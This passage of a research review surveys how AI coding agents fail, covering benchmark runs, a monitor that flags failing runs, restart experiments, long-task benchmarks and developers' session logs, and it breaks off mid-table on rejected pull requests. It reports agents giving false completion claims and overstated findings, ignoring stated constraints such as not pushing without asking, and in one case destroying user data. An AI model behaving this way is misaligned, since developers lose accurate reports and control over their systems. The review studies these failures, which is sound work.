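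The biggest reported difference between successful and failed runs is how agents responded to error signals. Both groups received signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed runs had a response before lock-in. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because responses in failed runs counted only before lock-in, and many of those runs produced their first visible sign of trouble later. Successful runs had no such deadline. An agent that responds well is also more likely to succeed. Still, the gap is large enough that ignoring errors probably contributes to failure.

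Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took 12. The researchers suggest that agents limit how long they spend on a repair before rethinking the diagnosis. The limit would have to be well above five steps, because half of the successful recoveries took at least that long.

Agents also differ before anything goes wrong. *Beyond Resolution Rates* covers 9,374 runs on 500 SWE-bench tasks. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of the run on testing also solved more tasks (0.50).

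Stronger models may read and test more, in which case forcing a weak model to do so would help less than these figures suggest. The two extremes were Claude 3 Opus, which began editing immediately and solved 15% of tasks, and an agent built on the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, which waited until about step nine and solved most of them. One exception was Trae, an agent using the Doubao model, which solved 78% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on testing. Agents also kept much the same habits on small and large fixes, so reading first may reflect how a model was trained more than any judgement about the task.

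Length is an even less reliable guide. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, but they did not compare runs on the same task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* did, and found the opposite. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) also notes that Majgaonkar and colleagues' three agents used different models, so apparent differences between the harnesses could come from the models.

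### Spotting lock-in while the agent works

*Failure as a Process* labels failures after they have happened. To test whether a monitor could spot them earlier, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the cases past lock-in. Its median lead time was zero, so it typically detected a failure only once the run was already lost. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

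The monitor caught 18.2% of cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Detection rose from 3% to 22% for runs where the agent had ignored a requirement, and from 15% to 32% for false premises. The extra information hardly helped with obstacles in the environment (38% to 42%), which were easier to spot. This makes sense because a missing network connection shows up in the record, whereas noticing that a page is in the wrong format requires checking the instructions.

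The 82% would probably be lower in practice because half of the test runs had failed. If only one run in eight failed, and all the false alarms came from successful runs, about 39% of the monitor's alarms would be correct, even if it behaved exactly as before. Most alarms would then interrupt an agent that was going to succeed.

### Testing the labels by restarting the agent

A label made in hindsight cannot show what the agent would have done on another try. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this directly. They rebuilt the state of the machine after a given step of a failed run, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates

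*V*ₜ = P(success | the first *t* steps, with the remaining step budget)

The harm done by step *t* is then the drop *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ. In one run on a matplotlib bug, the agent searched for the wrong part of the code at step 6. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

The main experiment covered 47 failed runs of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, and most had no such clear turning point. In 17 runs, a single drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps, and no single step can reasonably be called decisive.

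Four OpenAI models then read the same runs and marked the first mistake in each. For 66% of their labels, the chance of success did not fall at the marked step, and only seven of 162 labels fell on the largest drop. A human annotator did only somewhat better: the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten labels that the researchers could test. A first mistake may be harmless, whereas *Failure as a Process* asked for the decisive one and had two people check each run. Its labels may therefore be better, but nobody has tested them this way. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which labels decisive errors in longer runs by newer models, also relied on annotators' judgement and did not restart any agents.

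The restarts do support the finding that failure begins early. The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through a run, and in *Failure as a Process* the decisive error typically fell within the first quarter. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was reading code. A person who reviews only the edits would see the consequences of the mistake but not where the agent made it.

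However, the restarts suggest a longer recovery window. The chance of success became negligible a median of six steps after its largest drop, compared with the one-step window in the annotated runs. The agents, tasks and definitions all differ, but a longer window is to be expected. Repeated restarts can find recoveries that were still possible but happened not to occur in the single continuation an annotator sees.

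Some runs also have no chance of success from the start. Shen and colleagues ran each of 150 tasks eight times, and the agent failed all eight attempts on 28 of them. They restarted only runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved. *Failure as a Process* has one run per task for each combination of model and harness, so it cannot separate tasks that an agent sometimes solves from tasks that it always fails. Some of its decisive errors probably occurred in runs that were almost certain to fail anyway, and preventing those errors would have changed little.

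### How much still applies to newer agents

Most of the models in *Failure as a Process* date from 2025, and newer ones score far higher on similar tasks. The study's best combination of model and agent framework, GPT-5 in OpenHands, passed 45% of tasks. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%, both in Terminus 2.

Part of this gain may come from better tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the new version repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including some whose instructions did not match their tests. The study's 89 tasks may not be the same ones, but if they had similar flaws, some of its failed runs were not the agent's fault. Agents still often fail on harder work, and the best models passed only about 34% of Terminal-Bench 3.0's tasks when it came out.

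The harness may also matter less with newer models. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, switching harnesses changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by 19.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Failure as a Process* found larger gaps on Terminal-Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks in MiniSWE and 40% in Terminus 2. Each of those figures comes from about 89 single runs and has a standard error of four or five points. This gap is therefore probably not due to chance, though many of the smaller differences in that study could be.

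Newer agents' runs can also be shorter. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, used a program to classify the actions in 143,209 runs on recent bug reports. On a shared set of tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. An error at step 7, which came early in the 2025 runs, would fall in the middle of a run that short. The timings are therefore more useful as fractions of a run than as step numbers.

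The same study found no sign that letting a model think more leads to more wasted work at the end. Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from its low to its very high effort setting in Claude Code increased the average from 31.3 to 54.4 actions. Most of the extra actions went into exploring and reading code, and the number of actions after the last productive one fell by 0.5. But Badertdinov and Golubev count any edit to the program that runs without an error as productive, whether or not it helps. An agent that keeps repairing the wrong file would count as productive until its last edit, so this measure cannot show whether the most wasteful behaviour in the 2025 runs has become less common.

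## Benchmarks built from longer tasks

Most of the annotated runs came from fairly small tasks. The median failed run on Terminal-Bench ended at step 27, and the median reference fix in SWE-bench Verified changes only 25 lines, according to *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Five newer benchmarks require much more work per task. Agents score low on all of them, but this can come from looping, missing knowledge, poor design or strict scoring.

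### Five ways to lengthen a task

One way to make a longer task is to combine many changes. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent one release of a Python project and the notes for the next, and the agent has to make every change in the notes. One task covers a release of DVC, a tool for managing data files. Its notes list eight items, including more readable tables of results, a fixed progress bar and a workaround for a macOS security feature. Across all tasks, the reference solution edits an average of 21 files and has to pass an average of 874 tests.

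*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds dependencies between the changes. Its 112 tasks come from university course projects, the histories of open-source projects and series of research papers that build on one another. It splits each task into separately testable units, about 47 per task, and records which units have to come first. The "loop" in the name means the agent's ordinary working cycle, including any restarts, not getting stuck.

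*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 command-line projects that would take an expert an average of more than 1,000 minutes each, or about 17 hours. They include building programs from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring code. The researchers started with 958 course assignments and 50 everyday workflows, then removed tasks that Codex already handled well.

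Each task in LoLBench starts from a proposal, the kind of document in which large open-source projects often discuss a major feature before anyone writes the code. Python's proposal 617, for instance, described a new parser for the language. The benchmark's 100 proposals average about 5,000 words, and the software they would change averages 2.4 million lines. The agent has to work out which parts of the system to change.

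In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the requirements change after the agent has written the code. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, or 196 stages in total. The agent builds a program in the first stage and extends its own code in every later one. Each stage is a new session, so the agent has only the code to work from.

All five benchmarks test both the new behaviour and whether the agent has broken anything that worked before:

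| Benchmark | Models tested | Needed for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO | 18, up to GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 | Every test for a release | 39.6% (GLM-4.7) |
| LoopsBench | Up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Every unit of a task | 25.0% (Opus 4.7) |
| LongCLI-Bench | 9, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Every test for a project | 16.7% (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
| SlopCodeBench | 15, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Every test at one stage, old and new | 14.8% of stages (GPT-5.5) |
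| LoLBench | 6, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Every test for a proposal | 14% (Opus 5) |

The first four results are already out of date. LoLBench dates from September 2026, but it did not include the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, which now lead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164 on the research group Epoch AI's index of software engineering benchmarks. Current models would probably do better on all five benchmarks, so the kinds of failure are more useful than the scores.

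Le and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's 25% as the best score on SWE-EVO, but their full results include 39.6% for GLM-4.7 in the SWE-agent harness. GLM-4.7 solved only 4.2% of tasks in the OpenHands harness, although its patches applied without errors there. That is 19 of the 48 tasks in SWE-agent and two in OpenHands, a gap far too large to be chance. Something about OpenHands probably did not suit the model.

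### How much of the drop comes from scoring

GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO. Combining several issues into one task could produce such a drop even if the agent handled each issue as well as before. If a model fixes each issue with probability 0.728 and a release contains *n* independent issues, it completes the release with probability 0.728ⁿ, which is 28% for four issues and 20% for five.

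The SWE-EVO tasks that Le and colleagues grouped as hardest had an average of 15 linked pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review. The easiest group averaged fewer than two. So the drop in performance is, on its own, weak evidence that agents lose track during long runs.

Partial scores are much higher than scores for whole tasks. On LoLBench, Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 53% of the tests for new behaviour and completed 26% of the proposals' sections, but only 14% of whole proposals. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of stages. The share rises to 28.1% without the tests carried over from earlier stages, and to 66.8% with only the tests of core behaviour. One early mistake can make every later stage fail, even if the agent's new code is correct.

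SWE-EVO's partial score, the fix rate, is the share of new tests that pass, but it drops to zero if even one old test fails. An agent that makes 14 of 15 changes correctly but breaks one old feature therefore gets the same score as one that does nothing. This is a reasonable standard for a release, but it doesn't measure how far the agent got. GPT-5.4 had a fix rate of 34%.

On LongCLI-Bench, 38% of Opus 4.6's runs and 65% of DeepSeek-V3.1's completed less than 30% of the required sub-steps. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents usually fail early. The annotated runs also point to early errors, but a low score does not show when the agent failed. If the agent's last edit prevents the program from starting, nearly every test fails, even if most of the code is right.

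### Getting stuck, giving up and misreading the task

Le and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the failed SWE-agent runs and give each one main cause:

| Category | What the agent did | Models where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Misread or ignored a requirement | GPT-5 |
| Incorrect implementation | Changed a plausible part of the code, but wrongly or incompletely | Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b |
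| Tool use | Made failed edits, used wrong paths or missed tests | Smaller GPT-5 models |
| Syntax error | Wrote code that could not run | Smaller GPT-5 models |
| Stuck in loop | Kept reading, editing or testing without real progress | DeepSeek-R1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o |
| Gave up prematurely | Stopped while reasonable next steps remained | o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o |

A seventh category covers rare or unclear cases. Instruction-following errors made up over 60% of GPT-5's failures, while looping and giving up were more common in older models. This suggests that looping becomes less important as models improve, but the labels are weak evidence because nobody has checked them against human judgement. The judge had to choose the most fundamental cause of each failure. If an agent misread a requirement and then spent 50 steps repairing the wrong code, the run could count as a misreading, and the results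 would not show the loop. The harnesses stopped each run after 100 model calls or iterations, so an agent may sometimes have run out of steps before it dealt with every item in the notes.

Looping is more prominent in LongCLI-Bench. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs, mostly from Codex and Claude Code, and named repetitive loops as one of three main causes of failure. In a typical case, the agent made a superficial fix, reran the command, got the same error and repeated this until it reached the step limit. Because the code changes each time, this is closer to repeatedly fixing the wrong fault than to exact repetition. The other two causes were mistaking an environment problem for a fault in the code, and breaking existing features or forgetting earlier constraints.

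Feng and colleagues do not count how many runs each cause affected, so loops may have been common, or rare but striking. The average run in Codex or Claude Code lasted 9 to 18 minutes, so agents cannot often have been stuck for hours.

When people supplied a plan with the main steps but no code, Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 15.0% to 41.7%. Opus also took slightly less time than it had without a plan. Letting the agents rework their projects with feedback from the tests gave similar success rates, at 55% and 40%, but took Opus nearly three times as long as working from a plan. Many of the original failures were therefore within the models' ability to fix, given either a good approach or information about what was still wrong. With only 20 tasks, the differences in success rate between plans and feedback are too small to be meaningful.

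On LoopsBench, some agents stopped while they could still make progress. Some runs contained units for which the agent had written no code, and agents sometimes skipped hard units in favour of easier ones. When an outside program restarted the agent on the unfinished units, Opus 4.7, the best agent, solved 25.0% of tasks, up from 17.0%. Every other model also improved, except Qwen2.5-72B, which solved no tasks with or without restarts.

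### Incomplete plans and too few tests

Li and colleagues compared each agent's recorded plan with the dependencies they had found in the original project. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's links that are correct (precision, *P*) with the share of the real links that it included (recall, *R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a project has four real dependencies and the plan lists three, two of them correct, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. Claude Code scored 0.71, Codex 0.67 and mini-SWE-agent 0.27. Claude Code and Codex also tended to split the work into too many parallel parts, mostly because their plans left out a dependency that required one part to come first.

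With GPT-5.4 as the model, harnesses with more complete plans generally solved more tasks. Codex solved 18.8% and mini-SWE-agent 7.1%. But harnesses differ in many other ways, and an agent may account for a dependency without writing it in its plan. On LoLBench, Opus 5 solved 14 of the 100 tasks in both Claude Code and the smaller mini-SWE-agent, although mini-SWE-agent took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

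Agents also wrote few tests of their own. Claude Code averaged 28 and mini-SWE-agent 11, far fewer than the projects' own suites contained. Fewer than half of the agents' tests failed before the agent's change and passed after it, as a test of new behaviour should. The agents could already read the benchmark's tests, so this may be less careless than it seems. But they could not see whether those tests passed at each evaluation checkpoint, so they had to run them themselves to notice that a later change had broken earlier work.

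Claude Code broke 7.1% of the behaviour that had previously passed, while mini-SWE-agent, a smaller harness, broke 0.24%. Mini-SWE-agent had completed less work that could break, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was better at preserving working behaviour.

Splitting long work across fresh contexts did not stop agents from breaking completed work either. Li and colleagues compared four ways of keeping an agent working. The most successful method, Claude Code's dynamic workflows, gives parts of the task to separate workers. It used about 98 contexts per run, counting each summary or restart as a new one, and solved 24.1% of tasks. The "Ralph loop", which starts a new session for the remaining work, used 13 and solved 7.8%. Yet the workflows broke completed work 0.36 times per run, compared with 0.17 for the Ralph loop. Three of the four reported success rates do not match any whole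 number of tasks out of 112, so the methods probably did not all run on the same tasks. Even so, the figures show that new contexts need a reliable record of what must keep working.

### Code that passes its tests but is hard to extend

Tests can also miss damage that makes later changes harder. Take the duration function again. At first it only has to handle hours and minutes, and then a new requirement adds weeks and days. An agent might copy the existing block for each unit:

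```
def minutes(text):
    total = 0
    if "w" in text:
        part, text = text.split("w")
        total += int(part) * 10080
    if "d" in text:
        part, text = text.split("d")
        total += int(part) * 1440
    if "h" in text:
        part, text = text.split("h")
        total += int(part) * 60
    if "m" in text:
        part, text = text.split("m")
        total += int(part)
    return total
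```

This function works, but a loop over a short table of units and their lengths would return the same results, so tests of the results can't distinguish the two. If the next requirements are to accept decimals and full words such as "hours", each change has to be made in four places in the copied version but only one in the table version.

SlopCodeBench measures this damage in two ways. The first is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of branches in a function. Each function *f* then gets a weight that also depends on its length:

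mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The function above has four branches and a complexity of 5, so it adds nothing to erosion. If the agent then adds two more checks to each of the four blocks and the function grows to 36 lines, its complexity rises to 13 and its mass is 13 × √36 = 78. If the program has two other functions, each with a complexity of 4, 16 lines and therefore a mass of 16, the total mass is 110 and erosion is 78/110, or 71%. With the table, no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is zero.

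The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If the four copied blocks take up 32 of the program's 68 lines, verbosity is at least 47%.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in real runs. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Seven command-line options each had their own pair of nearly identical branches. Across all models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

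Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Agents' code had twice the erosion (0.68 compared with 0.34) and 2.3 times the verbosity of these projects. They report that erosion also rises about five times as fast in agents' code, but this compares a benchmark stage, which adds a whole feature, with a single commit, which may change one line. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, so some deterioration is normal.

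It is less clear that poor structure caused the agents to fail. Agents passed the core tests in 64.6% of stages at the start and 35.5% at the end, but the later requirements may have been harder. Erosion had almost no correlation with the success rate at the next stage (−0.02), while the total amount of code had a somewhat stronger one (−0.21).

Instructions to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. This suggests that poor structure was not the main cause of failure, since cleaner code should then have helped. A more direct test would give agents the same late requirement, starting from either their own code or a clean version. Looping is also unlikely to explain many of GPT-5.5's failures, because the model averaged six minutes per stage and the limit was two hours.

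These results are consistent with a design problem that does most of its harm later. Eight stages may be too few for the problem to stop an agent, but it would have more time to do harm in a project that grows for years.

### Missing parts of a large system

LoLBench provides the clearest evidence of missing knowledge. Across its 28 combinations of model and harness, excluding one that often timed out, agents changed only about 37% to 65% of the existing files that the reference solution changed. The usual problem was that the agent found only some of the relevant modules. On SWE-bench, by contrast, most failed patches changed every correct file.

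Peng and colleagues used rules and a model judge to divide the blame for each failure among phases of the work. They assigned about a third of the blame to finding the right code, about a quarter to editing, and about 12% to unsuccessful repair, where most loops would probably fall. These shares depend partly on the reference solution, and a different set of files could sometimes have worked too.

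An experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers added a list of the files in the reference solution and a description of its programming interfaces to each proposal:

| Agent | Proposal only | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

The agents could write much more of the code once they knew where it belonged and how the parts should connect. Some of the gain may have come from learning the exact names the tests expected, which an agent could not always have worked out from the proposal. The experiment gave agents both kinds of information together, so it cannot separate their effects. Even with this help, the best agent failed on two-thirds of the tasks, so finding the right code was only part of the problem.

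### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measures length in human working time instead of files or steps. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on many tasks. The curve can take the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. Suppose a model has a 40-hour horizon and *b* is 1. It would then succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 33% of 80-hour tasks. A 40-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for 40 hours, or that it completes every shorter task.

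*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) traces the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. The latest estimate is a working week, which Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra. That is 1.7 doublings longer than the figure for Opus 4.6, or just over six months' growth at one doubling every 3.6 months.

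LongCLI-Bench shows why the horizon does not carry over directly to other tasks. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the projects averaged about 17 hours. With *b* at 1, the curve would predict success on about 42% of them, but the model succeeded on 16.7%. Task selection probably explains part of the gap, because Feng and colleagues removed tasks that an agent could already do. Two tasks that take a person equally long can also differ greatly in how much the agent has to discover for itself. The horizon does not show why a model failed, so a longer one could reflect fewer loops, more knowledge or better planning.

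### Relying on first attempts and overstating results

Newer models can also stop looking for a better solution too soon. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent one.

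Epoch AI also tested models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on its scoring guide, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models in that round met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

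Much of this work is not coding, but the weaknesses models showed in the research tasks also matter for coding agents. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise argues from two case studies that success on tasks with easily checked answers does not show that agents can do open-ended research. A failing test gives an agent a reason to change its approach, but a mediocre design or a weak experiment may produce no error.

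Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If coding agents share this preference, an agent asked to check its work may only confirm its first attempt.

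## Records of developers' real sessions

When an agent overlooks its own mistake, the developer may still catch it. Benchmark runs don't include a developer, but some developers publish complete records of their sessions, including their own messages. These records show which failures developers object to, how often they step in and how much of the agent's code they keep.

### Finding failures through developers' objections

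*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. Most date from September 2024 to April 2026 and came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions described in a separate study.

The researchers counted a failure only if the developer's later messages revealed it, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that a feature was still broken. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible failures with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each one, and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Many of the rejected cases flagged agent behaviour that the developer never complained about. Others depended on information missing from the log, most often whether the agent had carried out an action.

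Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also checked 30 sessions and found that the method had caught most of the episodes in them. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole process on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4. The count therefore seems reliable for what it measures, but the labels are less reliable, especially for causes, where GPT-5.4 matched the experts' labels 72% of the time.

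### What developers object to

An episode can take more than one form, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
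| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken constraints range from minor to serious. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and one turned a small database change into a full migration. Part of the problem is that an agent can overlook a written instruction such as "never push without asking", whereas a permission setting would block the push. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of 30 public incidents, found that even experienced developers could not always tell whether the software enforced a rule or only passed it to the model.

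When an agent misread a request, the request had often left out a detail. One developer asked for pagination and got a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled, then had to ask how to reach the next page.

The inaccurate reports include many false completions. In one session, the developer asked the agent to check every item of a task, and the agent reported that all ten were complete. The developer's next message contained an error about a missing database column. Inaccurate reports also include honest mistakes, so the category is broader than the invented evidence that annotators found in benchmark runs.

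Of the study's categories, wrong diagnosis is the closest to an agent repeatedly repairing the wrong fault. One developer's website failed to build because of warnings in several named files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors. In 41% of wrong-diagnosis episodes, the agent had acted before looking at enough of the project. The study has no category for loops, so it doesn't measure how common they are, though Meta has measured this separately.

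The logs often don't show why an agent went wrong. The most common cause, at 36.5% of episodes, was that the agent did not follow a clear instruction, which mostly restates the failure. In another 26.9%, GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause. Only 4.3% involved losing earlier context, possibly because half of the sessions had no more than about three to five messages from the developer.

In about 90% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed existing user data. Its next set of changes would have deleted the user accounts again.

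### Differences between settings and over time

Developers objected more often in code editors such as Cursor, with 0.132 episodes per user message, than on the command line, with 0.051. But command-line agents such as Claude Code often receive broader tasks, so one message can lead to much more work, and developers may watch that work less closely. Damage on the command line was also more likely to spread beyond the code. Among episodes with system damage, 31% of those on the command line affected the wider project, for example by committing work to the wrong branch, compared with 13% in editors. Another 8% affected outside systems, compared with 2% in editors.

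The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface itself may not explain these gaps. But the command line still had a higher share of broken constraints when Tang and colleagues compared only SpecStory sessions.

Failures also tended to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. This does not show that one bad session causes another, because some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more. If half of all sessions came from repositories where 62% of sessions have an episode, and the other half from repositories where 20% do, we would see about the same two figures even if sessions had no influence on each other.

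Malformed commands were the most likely to recur, which fits this explanation. If a developer's machine uses PowerShell and the agent keeps writing commands for a different shell, starting a new session doesn't fix the mismatch.

The fitted rate of episodes fell by about 0.12 per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. The growing use of command-line agents, which have a lower rate, may explain part of this fall. The researchers checked the trends for individual forms separately in each setting but do not report doing so for the overall rate.

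Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the shares of wrong diagnoses, faulty code and doing too much fell. The rise in broken constraints was significant in both settings, but the rise in inaccurate reports was not significant in either setting alone. It may largely reflect the shift to the command line, where inaccurate reports are more common.

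Inaccurate reports can also make up a growing share of episodes even as agents make fewer such reports. If episodes fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share of inaccurate reports rose from 18% to 26%, inaccurate reports would fall from 3.6 to 2.6 per 100 messages.

### Do agents recover without help?

Only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.3%) had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0% (about 45 episodes).

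These figures cannot show that agents almost never recover without help, because a failure normally entered the study only if the developer's reaction revealed it. Mistakes that an agent fixed before replying were usually not counted.

Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in a session. It fixes seven after tests fail, before it reports back. The developer objects to two more, and the agent fixes those. The developer then repairs the last one by hand without mentioning it. The study would record two episodes, both resolved after pushback, even though the agent fixed most of its mistakes without the developer's help.

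Some of the other 90.7% of episodes may have been resolved, because a developer whose problem is fixed often sends the next request without confirming that the fix worked.

Benchmark runs are better evidence than session logs of whether agents can recover on their own, because no developer is present. In *Failure as a Process*, most successful runs included at least one recovery. Clear error messages seem to help, judging by the session logs. Malformed commands usually produce an error at once, and agents made the correction themselves in about 20% of the visible resolutions of these errors.

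### SWE-chat: most sessions succeed, with many corrections

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection that supplied the 5,785 sessions in the first study, so the two studies are not independent. Developers contribute by installing Entire.io, a tool that records their sessions and links them to the code they commit. By September 2026, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

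Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well each session met the developer's requests on a scale from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Human raters gave 88 of 100 sessions a score of at least 50, although their individual scores agreed only moderately. The true success rate is probably lower because the log is not saved if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. If 20% of all sessions ended that way and scored zero, the average score would fall from 73 to 59.

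In one of the worst sessions, which scored 10, the agent got stuck on a wrong diagnosis. It kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the developer corrected it, and never checked its assumption before making another edit.

In Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. A turn is one message from the developer and everything the agent does in response. The pushback rate is about nine times the rate of breakdowns per message that Tang and colleagues found on the command line. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Baumann and colleagues also count developers who change their minds, such as someone who asks for a list sorted by name and then wants it sorted by date. Tang and colleagues counted breakdowns that materially slowed the developer down, and one breakdown could include several objections. The small model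 used to label messages as pushback or not matched human judgement 79% of the time.

Interrupting an agent can be a sensible way to prevent a mistake. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish its plan and start work, although this action made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Developers were apparently reading the plan and changing course before the agent wrote any code. This is a good time to intervene, because Shen and colleagues found in their restart experiments that the largest drop in the chance of success usually came no later than the first edit.

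About 59% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit. Developers deleted roughly 30%, and the agent or developer rewrote most of the rest. In the April release, which covered about a third as many sessions, 44% reached a commit. Agents may have improved, but the mix of projects also changed, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of their output survived, compared with 56% when developers wrote some of the code too. The agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the developers may have checked it less carefully.

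Most of these turns were too short to show how agents handle long unattended work. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. The logs therefore mostly show people steering agents through many small pieces of work, and the agents rarely ran long enough to loop for hours.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Pull requests show what happens to an agent's changes after a session. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents in 2025. Projects merged 71.5% of them, but this average depends heavily on OpenAI's Codex, which submitted almost two-thirds of the pull requests and had 82.6% of its own merged. The other four agents together had 51% merged. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes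 and 55% for performance improvements.

The researchers then looked for the main reason behind 600 rejections, of which 562 were still accessible:

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
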